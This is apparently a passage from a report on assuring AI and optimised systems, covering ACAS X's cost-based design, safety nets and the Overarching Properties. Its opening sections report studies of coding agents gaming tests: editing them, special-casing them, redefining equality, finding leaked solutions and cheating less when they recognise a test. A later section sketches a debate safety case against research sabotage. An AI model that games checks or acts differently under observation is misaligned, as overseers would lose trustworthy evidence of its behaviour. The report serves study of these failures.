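GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks based on real, multi-file software projects and 2.9 percent of shorter, self-contained problems when one expected value in the tests was wrong. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

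Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Hidden tests.** Cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
- **Read-only tests.** Models could no longer edit the tests, which stopped most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.1. They could still write special answers for them.
- **Stricter instructions.** On one set of short problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent with the loosest wording to 1 percent with the strictest.
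- **A way out.** When models could flag a faulty task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on one set of the larger tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 examined how rewarding a model for cheating affects its other behaviour. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception and the sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a tester who only chatted with the model would have missed it. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed worked better, though researchers still poorly understand why. A faulty reward on one kind of task can therefore change behaviour on tasks where the reward was never used, which is troubling for an assessor.

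### Do newer models cheat less?

By late 2026, some of the best models were cheating much less on some tests. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs in which models had passed a task. They used language models to check each run for evidence that the model had deliberately exploited the test. The clearest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. For each company, the figures for the two older models cover the same tasks, which both models passed. The newest model passed fewer tasks, so its figure covers fewer.

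| Model | Tasks passed | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many of the violations involved looking through a project's version history, which still contained the official solution. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. Some of Fable 5's apparent ability had therefore come from finding answers. Luo and colleagues caution that the models did not all run under the same conditions, including access to the internet and version history.

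An independent test also found low cheating rates for OpenAI and Anthropic agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so they don't end up in training data. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating in 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

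*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports different figures for the same two Claude models on another benchmark, about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Peralice calls the results in this blog post very tentative. Such disagreements are to be expected, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence about a task with different loopholes.

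The same blog post gives evidence that a model may cheat less when told it is being tested, a problem that better scenarios may not solve. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, but if the effect is general, tests that models can recognise as tests will underestimate how often they cheat in service.

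Anthropic's own checks also found signs that models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43 percent of audit transcripts had internal evidence linking awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an assessor can't correct the test results for the effect.

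### How much does independence help?

Certification already has several kinds of independence. EASA asks for test data that the developers didn't use in training, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to carry out many checks, and AMLAS-RL hides the verification plan from the developers. These measures protect against memorised answers, an author's blind spots and tuning to the test. They help against gaming only if the test also measures success differently from the training objective.

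Take the hospital robot that earns points by rolling back and forth past a scanner with the same parcel.

| Test | How testers measure success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New wards and parcels | Scans | Pass |
| The same trial run by an independent team | Scans | Pass |
| Slippery floors and noisy sensors | Scans | Pass |
| An ordinary shift | Nurses count the parcels they receive | Fail |

The first three tests share the reward's flaw. Robustness tests are particularly easy to overrate, because an exploit can be as reliable as the intended behaviour. OpenAI's boat, for example, could presumably have kept circling in choppier water. An independent team will detect the robot's exploit only if the team chooses its own measure or watches what happens, and a written requirement about scans would give the team a reason to do neither.

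Keeping a requirement out of the reward can preserve it as an independent measure, as long as developers don't then use it to choose among large numbers of agents. Suppose a team trains 1,000 agents, and 5 percent of them learn an exploit that always passes the final test. The test is hard, so only 5 percent of the other agents pass. Then 50 agents pass by using the exploit and about 48 pass without it, so a randomly chosen agent that passes is more likely than not to have used the exploit. If half of the other agents could pass, those using the exploit would make up only about 10 percent of the agents that passed.

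This differs from passing by luck because repeating the same test would not expose the exploit. Hard requirements make the problem worse, since they eliminate agents that do the task as intended and leave those that exploit the test. If the test were the nurses' count, selection would favour any robot that inflated it, perhaps by delivering one order in two parcels.

Hidden tests also have to stay hidden. Rogero cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. A landing camera can't expose hidden tests this way, but its developers could still fit it to them over repeated rounds, as with the York vehicle.

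Luo and colleagues suggest examining passes as well as failures, a check that certification could borrow. Testers normally investigate a failure because something is visibly wrong, but a system that games its objective produces a pass. Judging whether a model earned its pass isn't always easy. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 passes and agreed on 34.

Luo and colleagues also found that a patch could stop a replay of the recorded cheat but leave the same protected information reachable by another route. They therefore ran new attempts after each repair and audited any passes. None of the attempts against their final patches reached the protected information, though they tried this on only three cases. An engineer who fixes a loophole in a reward should likewise retrain the agent and run new tests, because repeating the failed test would only check for the known exploit.

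METR warns against penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor detects cheating, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring function. In certification terms, this means correcting the objective and keeping the monitor as an independent measure.

### Can a narrow classifier game its objective?

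Much of this evidence comes from general agents that can read files, write code and try again. A narrow classifier trained on labelled examples arguably has little room to do anything similar, because it can't edit its tests or choose its next input, and it gives one of a fixed set of answers. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes gaming more likely. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, had the highest rate of exploitation, at 13.9 percent. Two Claude models had a rate of zero.

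The objection is right about active cheating, but a classifier can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what people care about. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and others of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models learned to identify scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

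Suppose a data set has 1,000 scans from hospital A, where 300 patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 20 do. A classifier ignores the lungs and gives every scan from A the same high score and every scan from B the same low one. A common metric is how often a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. By this metric, the classifier scores 76 percent on the full data set but 50 percent within either hospital, the same as guessing.

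A separate test set of any size from the same two hospitals would reproduce the 76 percent. It would satisfy a rule against reusing training images, and every label could be correct. The fault is in the training objective, which rewards telling the hospitals apart as well as recognising disease. Testers could detect this fault by scoring each hospital separately or by using scans from a third hospital.

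Shortcuts are easier to contain than an agent's exploits. A classifier can use only patterns that exist in its data, and it can't create new situations to find others. Collecting data from more places breaks many of the accidental patterns. The draft aviation standard ED-324 leaves out reinforcement learning, so it avoids the kinds of gaming that METR described, but not shortcuts.

A landing camera could learn a shortcut if the company filmed most of its close-range images at a single airport. The terminal building would then help to predict a short distance, and this would also work on test images from the same flights. Experts reviewing the camera's operational design domain might list sun angle, visibility and runway markings without thinking of terminal buildings. Testing on images from airports where the company never filmed, with a separate score for each airport, would probably be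 enough to catch the shortcut even if the assessor hadn't guessed it.

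## A certified system built from a cost function: ACAS X

Aviation regulators have already accepted one system whose behaviour comes from optimising an objective. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tracks nearby aircraft and, in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Its developers assigned costs to unwanted events and had a computer work out the advice with the lowest expected cost, rather than writing rules for when to give each instruction.

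ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, a collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry. TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies many hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025), a review by a team that includes ACAS X developers, cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both do and their pilots comply. But the rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the last update took nearly six years despite containing few changes. It also reports that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts in US terminal areas occurred during normal operations.

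### From costs to a table of advice

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early research version of ACAS X. The system represents an encounter with five variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory, including how soon the pilot will respond to it. Dividing these variables into steps gives 8.7 million states. In each state, the system can give no advisory or advise a climb or descent at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute, subject to limits on which advisories can follow one another.

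The developers gave each event a cost.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 |
| Alerting the pilot | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory, for example from climb to descend | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

They also needed a model of what might happen next. It gives the probability of each possible next state, allowing for random vertical accelerations and the pilot's delay in responding. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether a near collision has occurred, and works backwards one second at a time using

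*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)]

Here *J*ₖ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* seconds to go, *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of advisory *a*, and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that *a* leads from *s* to state *s*′. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a table with the expected cost of every available advisory in every state. In flight, the system consults the table once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. Because its sensors are imprecise, it averages the costs over the states the aircraft might be in, weighting each state by its probability.

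Dynamic programming directly calculates the advice with the lowest expected cost, so ACAS X largely avoids the inner alignment problem, in which a trained system pursues something other than its training objective. If the advice is bad, the likely causes are the costs, the model of how aircraft and pilots behave, or the approximations that keep the table small.

### How the alert cost changes the advice

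A simplified encounter with invented numbers shows how much the system's advice depends on one cost. The system can stay silent or advise a descent. Twenty seconds before the aircraft meet, there is a 10 percent chance that the intruder will stay on a collision course and a 90 percent chance that it will level off harmlessly. Advising a descent now leaves a 0.1 percent chance of a near collision. Ten seconds later, the system will know what the intruder has done. If the intruder is still on a collision course, advising a descent then leaves a 5 percent chance of a near collision, and staying silent leaves a 50 percent chance.

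Suppose an alert costs 0.01. The calculation starts with the later decision, where a descent costs 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 and silence costs 0.50, so the system should advise a descent. At the earlier decision, an immediate descent costs 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. Waiting costs only 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, because an alert will usually be unnecessary. The best policy is therefore to wait.

With an alert cost of 0.001, descending immediately costs 0.002 and waiting costs 0.0051, so the system should alert at once. Above an alert cost of about 0.0044, waiting becomes the better choice. At an alert cost of 0.5, even a late descent costs more than giving no alert.

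| Alert cost | Best advice | Encounters with an alert | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Descend at once | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | Wait, then descend if necessary | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | Never alert | 0% | 5% |

Each policy is the correct solution for its alert cost, so checking the calculation would not show which policy people should want. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that they chose the costs in their early version "somewhat arbitrarily". They treated one near collision as being as bad as 100 alerts. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near collision is an actual collision below one in ten, which implies that preventing one collision is worth more than 1,000 alerts, and few people could say offhand whether that number is right.

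The choice between advisories can also be close. In one simulated encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe, the expected cost was 0.012 for an advisory to descend, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for one to climb.

### Judging the costs by their results

The developers therefore judged the costs mainly by how the resulting tables behaved. In one million simulated head-on encounters, the early version had 3 near collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS, and alerted 31 percent less often. But this simulation used the same kind of motion model as the optimisation, so a mistake in the model could have gone unnoticed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tried the logic on a separate encounter model derived from nine months of US radar data, where it again had fewer near collisions than TCAS. It gave about as many alerts as TCAS with an alert cost of 0.01, and far fewer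 with a cost of 0.1.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that, in further tests, ACAS X gave 2,783 more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The model used to optimise ACAS X did not explicitly include these approaches. The team found the problem because it tested particular airport procedures separately instead of relying on the overall average, on which ACAS X did better than TCAS. The developers later optimised a separate table for parallel approaches.

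Holland and colleagues then spent fifteen months working through nine versions of the logic. They measured safety, disruption to normal traffic and how acceptable pilots would find the advice. Their main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. To measure disruption, they replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded in 21 busy terminal areas. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and tried the logic in a cockpit simulator.

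The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The designers had set the cost of a reversal too low, so they raised it and made the cost of a second reversal infinite.

Another fault was that the cost function left out how much an alert would change the aircraft's vertical speed. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive ones that tell pilots to climb or descend. The designers raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many of the disruptive alerts with milder ones, such as an instruction to level off.

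| Measure | First version compared with TCAS | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Substantially lower | 59% lower (1.48% against 3.60%) |
| All alerts | Fewer | 50% or 59% fewer (the paper gives both figures) |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advice to cross the intruder's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |

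The ninth version still strengthened its advice 6 percent more often than TCAS, because it tended to start with a mild instruction. Holland and colleagues also separated the near collisions that a system fails to prevent from those it causes. The near collisions caused by the system fell from 1.62 percent to 0.81 percent of the number expected without any system.

These measures were only partly independent of the cost function. Both the costs and the risk ratio define a near collision as two aircraft being less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If that boundary were wrong, optimisation and evaluation would share the error. Katz and colleagues explain that it reflects the typical size of crewed aircraft and that researchers have proposed smaller boundaries for small drones. The ACAS X team also changed the costs after seeing each set of results, so the measures gradually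 became targets. With so many encounters, the large improvements were unlikely to be due to luck, but tuning to these measures could not correct for anything they all left out.

### Asking people which design they prefer

Even with better measures, someone must decide how much extra disruption to accept for a given reduction in risk. In his master's thesis, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) developed a way to infer this from people's choices. Experts compare two designs and say which they prefer, so they don't have to supply numerical weights. Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer (2015) also published the method in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization*.

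For example, suppose design A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for avoiding needless alerts, while design B scores 0.8 and 0.7. Let *w* be the weight on safety and 1 − *w* the weight on alerts. An expert who prefers B implies that

0.8*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) > 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* is below 0.75. Further choices narrow the range. Lepird's method treats the weights as uncertain, allows for inconsistent answers, and can select the comparison that should reduce the uncertainty most.

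In a small test, Lepird started with a weight of 0.99 on avoiding near collisions and 0.01 on avoiding alerts. The weights inferred from an expert's comparisons of designs were 0.508 and 0.492. An optimiser using the original weights put too much emphasis on safety and too little on the number of alerts. Weights that sound reasonable in the abstract can thus be far from those that fit an expert's choices between actual designs.

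Lepird then used the method on ACAS X, adjusting eight costs and measuring twelve aspects of performance. The FAA, a European air traffic research programme, potential manufacturers and pilot associations compared five of the best designs found so far. They wanted improvement on three measures and were willing to accept worse results on two others. The optimiser ran again with the new weights and improved all three. Three other measures rose by 9 to 33 percent, presumably a deterioration. Lepird cautions that this was not a rigorous test, since the second round started where the first had finished and might have improved the results anyway.

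Preference elicitation comes close to validating an objective, because people with a stake in the system judge its results. But they can only weigh the measures that someone chose to show them. Lepird withheld the names of the twelve measures because the trade-offs were potentially sensitive. An outsider can see that the weight on "Metric 12" rose from 0.05 to 0.232, but not which measure the experts valued so highly.

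### Looking for unsafe advice

Even millions of simulations can miss a rare combination of speeds and positions. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically, for each advisory, the situations in which a pilot who followed it would stay clear of the intruder, under stated assumptions about how both aircraft moved. They proved the result with theorem-proving software and compared it with the advice from a version of ACAS X then in development. In some situations the advice was unsafe by their criterion.

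Such a conflict may reveal a mistake or a deliberate trade-off. The proof requires safety in every case its assumptions cover, whereas the cost function allows a small chance of a near collision to avoid many needless alerts. People who understand the encounter have to decide whether the conflict is a mistake or a trade-off. The formal analysis helps by giving them specific cases to consider and a definition of safe advice that doesn't depend on the costs.

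Development continued for another three years. Researchers used *adaptive stress testing*, a method based on reinforcement learning, to search for the most likely ways a prototype could fail. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018 as the replacement for TCAS. Formal analysis also continued, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game in which both aircraft make choices.

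ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, was tested in real aircraft as well as in simulation. During two major test campaigns, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which Katz and colleagues say uncovered several performance problems. A later nine-month evaluation in normal operations across the United States led to changes in the warnings that draw pilots' attention to nearby traffic and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

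### The table becomes the requirement

RTCA's standard for ACAS Xa, DO-385, specifies the result of this work. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) explains that the standard supplies cost tables and an implementation in the programming language Julia. The committees that develop such standards include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions. They see regular performance results during development and must reach consensus before publication. The FAA then uses a Technical Standard Order, TSO-C219, to tell manufacturers how to build compliant equipment.

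A manufacturer therefore doesn't set the penalty for an alert. It has to build equipment that reproduces the accepted logic, and ordinary verification is well suited to checking that. The developers and the standards committee had to decide earlier whether the objective was right. If they overlooked a flaw, every compliant unit would reproduce it. But they could correct a flaw in the table by issuing a new table, without asking each manufacturer to rewrite a complicated set of rules.

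The table contains only part of the objective. Katz and colleagues describe "online" costs that the software applies in flight, for requirements that are difficult to include in the optimisation. These costs can discourage a descent near the ground, or stop two aircraft from choosing incompatible manoeuvres. Changing them could change the advice even if the table stayed the same, so an assessor needs to examine both.

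Checks also continue after the system enters service. Whenever ACAS X or TCAS advises a manoeuvre, it broadcasts details that regulators and researchers can collect. Monitoring of TCAS had shown the developers of ACAS X where TCAS alerts clashed with normal traffic.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and its tables are very large. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the original output of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. A horizontal table reduced by a factor of about 180 still takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight-management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to imitate the tables in much less space. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*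 (2026) tries to compress them without neural networks.

A network that imitates a table will get some entries wrong. Researchers have used formal methods to prove selected properties of these networks, for example that they always advise climbing when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. But a network can satisfy such properties and still differ from the table elsewhere.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center correct every difference with a "safety net". They run the trained network on every table entry and store the table's answer wherever the network's answer differs. In flight, the software first checks the stored corrections and uses the network only if it finds none. They built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes.

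| System | Entries | Network correct | Approximate corrections stored | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 7,500 | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 810,000 | 223 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same entries. This would normally make a test worthless, but their aim is to reproduce a finite table, so they can check every entry instead of estimating performance on new ones. They argue that this satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one requiring a limit on how much worse a model may perform in operation. pyCASX, the collision-avoidance system in Werner's case study, also uses neural networks for compression.

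The guarantee applies only to the entries in the table. Real aircraft will usually be between entries, and this safety net rounds each situation to the nearest entry, whereas the original systems interpolate. Its advice in flight could therefore differ from theirs even though it matches every entry. An earlier safety net used formal tools to check whole regions between entries, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one moment in the encounter.

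Christensen and colleagues use the table as the "formal ground truth", so their process cannot find a mistake in it. If they had used the first version from the fifteen-month tuning effort, which reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds, a perfect safety net would have reproduced all ten reversals and still matched 100 percent of the table. The table has the same role as the landing camera's labels, and an assessor needs separate evidence that it is right. That evidence exists for the accepted ACAS X tables, but it doesn't automatically apply to the simplified tables in this demonstration.

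### Could the same method work for a general AI system?

ACAS X had a narrow task. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* lists 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", and a computer can tell from the aircraft's positions whether a near collision has occurred. Nearly everyone agrees that near collisions are bad and that needless alerts are a nuisance. A general AI system that writes software or does office work can take a huge variety of actions, and its developers can't list every situation and look up what the system would do. Experts may need hours to judge one result, or may disagree about it.

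The simulations were also unusually trustworthy because aircraft obey well-understood physics and the developers had months of radar data and a large record of real TCAS encounters. A simulator for an office assistant would have to reproduce customers, colleagues and other software, including how they respond to the assistant. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, whereas ACAS X's fixed table gives the same advice for the same inputs, whether simulated or real.

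Developers of general AI systems can also use measures separate from the objective, at least in part. They can ask people to compare results, keep some tests out of training and examine apparent successes. This is harder than for ACAS X because each measure covers only a small share of what the system might do, and because a capable system may find ways to score well that aren't available to a table with 17 possible outputs. Developers also often lack a predecessor like TCAS, whose long service record gave ACAS X a standard to meet on each measure.

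It also helped that Kochenderfer and colleagues could recompute their table in about ten minutes on a desktop computer, although Lepird needed about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes to evaluate each new design. Retraining a large general model after every discovered fault would take far more computation, and could change behaviour that earlier tests had covered.

Narrower learned components fall in between. Developers can check a landing camera against surveyed runways and have experienced controllers judge an air traffic agent, so they could borrow much of the ACAS X method. They should still allow time for several rounds of correction. The ACAS X team included people with years of TCAS experience and had set a penalty for reversals from the start, but they found out how badly they had misjudged it only when they ran the first version.

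## Arguing that the objective itself is right

The ACAS X team had good evidence that its costs were sensible, but that evidence was scattered across simulations, cockpit trials and committee meetings. An assurance case gathers such evidence into one structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Robotaxi companies write one under UL 4600, and following AMLAS produces one for a learned component, although AMLAS assumes that the component's allocated requirements are correct. Holloway and Graydon leave words such as "compelling" and "valid" out of their definition because an assurance case can be neither. An assessor worried about a faulty objective needs to know whether the argument must show that the objective is right, and what evidence it offers.

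### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop that began an effort to reduce the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware to a few general properties. The resulting working group settled on three Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, defines roughly as follows:

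- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the record specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Innocuity is needed partly because manufacturers reuse components that have functions the new aircraft doesn't need.

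Suppose a hospital robot's written requirements specify only a label scan at the ward entrance, and the robot repeatedly carries the same parcel past the scanner. The robot has Correctness because it meets the requirements, but the requirements lack Intent because they omit the handover to a nurse that the hospital wanted. If they included the handover, the same behaviour would be a failure of Correctness. DO-178C lets a software team leave the system requirements to other people, but the Overarching Properties require somebody to argue that the requirements are right before the product can be approved.

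The group avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" because engineers already have their own meanings for them and tend to ignore new definitions. This was sensible, since "validation" means nearly opposite things in DO-254 and IEC 61508.

To show Intent, an applicant needs the written record, a safety assessment that defines the failure conditions, and a list of foreseeable operating conditions. The demonstration must be stronger for a higher development assurance level (DAL), but the applicant can choose the method, such as the reviews, analysis and simulator tests of ARP4754B.

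The applicant may also state two assumptions without justifying them: that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and that carrying out the safety assessment falls outside the properties. Holloway explains that aviation has long inferred people's competence from their success in following the rules. Holloway adds that if experience contradicts the assumption about stakeholders, the group could require applicants to demonstrate that it holds.

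The argument depends heavily on these assumptions. The record has to match the needs that stakeholders *express* and those that come from regulations and the safety assessment. If nobody had mentioned a fast landing on one wheel in standing water, the A320's braking logic could have matched its record, and the record could have matched everything anyone had asked for. Stakeholders are people with both an interest in the design and the authority to influence it. Passengers have only the interest, so they depend on regulators and safety engineers to speak for them.

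Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient for approval. Since 2016 the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but doesn't deserve approval, and by 2019 nobody had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a defender could dismiss an apparent counterexample like the braking logic by replying that the stakeholders or the safety assessment had fallen short, and the assumptions rule out such failures.

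The group spent two years trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so the group turned to explicit arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) gives guidance on writing and judging these arguments. The change makes the assessor's job harder. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway) explains that an applicant using a conventional standard negotiates how to meet agreed certification objectives, whereas an applicant using the properties must also propose and justify the objectives.

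### A detector for aircraft lights

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied the properties to ADIMA, a research system that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computer modules. ADIMA measures a device's voltage at several currents and compares the resulting curve with those it has learned. The prototype recognises LEDs of four colours. One neural network rejects unfamiliar devices and another classifies the colour. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire. The design covers cabin lighting at DAL D and emergency lighting at DAL A.

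The second network misclassified every motor and empty socket, mostly with complete confidence, so the system depends on the first network to reject them. The first network did so in the tests, but it let through a green LED of a different type that behaved electrically like a blue one. The written requirement was to identify colours, but the system had learned to recognise electrical curves, which reveal the colour only if each colour has its own curve.

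Another requirement limited errors in judging an LED's health to about 5 percent false positives and less than 1 percent false negatives. In tests, the first network classified 14 percent of new LEDs as aged and 16.5 percent of aged LEDs as new. Luettig and colleagues accepted both results, reasoning that an unusual new LED might wear out early and that an aged LED still lights up. That may be sensible, but whether the results break the limits depends on whether an aged LED counts as unhealthy, which is unclear from the requirement's wording.

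In their argument for emergency lighting, Luettig and colleagues marked every claim they needed but could not support, and several of these concerned Intent. They had listed the conditions that might affect an LED's curve, but could not show that the list was complete or say what analysis would be enough. They also found no guidance on which wrong devices to consider. They list validating intent among the open research questions for machine learning.

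Some of these gaps would exist without machine learning, since nobody could list every device that a mechanic might plug in by mistake. But an engineer could inspect the thresholds in a conventional detector and ask why each was there, whereas the examples determined much of ADIMA's behaviour. The Overarching Properties revealed the missing evidence, which is useful to an assessor, but they didn't provide a way to obtain it.

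Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies, including a geofence for drones, several code generators and five systems that use AI. In one, a neural network monitored the health of an aircraft battery. Its developers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because their data were not representative enough. They did establish Innocuity, so an assessor could accept that the monitor would do no harm without knowing whether it would do its job.

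Daw and Holloway say that real projects are using the properties successfully, but they don't report that any of the 14 led to a regulator's approval. It is still unclear whether any product has been approved this way.

### A safety case built on debate

Researchers studying advanced AI have started to write similar arguments for systems whose work people may be unable to check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The company then resets the data centre.

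The company trains the agent through debate. One AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. They follow one disagreement until they reach a claim simple enough for a model of a human judge to decide, and that decision determines their rewards. The hope is that people can judge a small claim even when the whole answer is too difficult for them to judge.

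The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting. For the agent, it rests on four others.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Proofs, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the agent isn't avoiding winning strategies | Nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of the last kind |
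| Playing well means giving correct answers almost all the time | A proof about the game, and tests of the human judges | Judges may share a bias, and one supporting claim has no evidence yet |
| Errors stay rare after deployment | Continued training with the same reward | The company must retrain often enough |
| Rare errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome | Isolation, resets and limits on the agent's tasks | The company must know how few bad actions could do serious harm |

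The outer alignment claim is that playing the game well means giving correct answers. To support it, Buhl and colleagues imagine a complete debate that follows every argument and counterargument and consults a judge about each. This debate could not be run in practice, so the company has to prove that the real game gives nearly the same answers, and then show that the imaginary debate's answers are mostly true.

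The step from the imaginary debate to the truth depends on further claims. Step-by-step argument must be a good way to find the truth, the human judges must not share a large systematic error, and the model that stands in for the judges must represent them faithfully. Small changes in the estimated probabilities must also not change the final answer, but Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box for this last claim blank.

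They also describe a possible loophole in which a debater uses a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. If the judge sees only the last small claim, nobody may notice the switch, so training could reward a false answer. Some debate formats let the opponent cross-examine and catch this, but the format in the sketch does not.

Repeating a debate may give little protection against mistakes the judges share. Buhl and colleagues propose debating the agent's final report several times and using it only if it passes every time. Suppose a false report has a 20 percent chance of passing one debate. If the debates fail independently, the chance that it passes ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if it passes because the judges share a mistaken belief, it could pass all ten. The landing camera's labels had the same problem, since adding more images did not correct the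 annotation guide.

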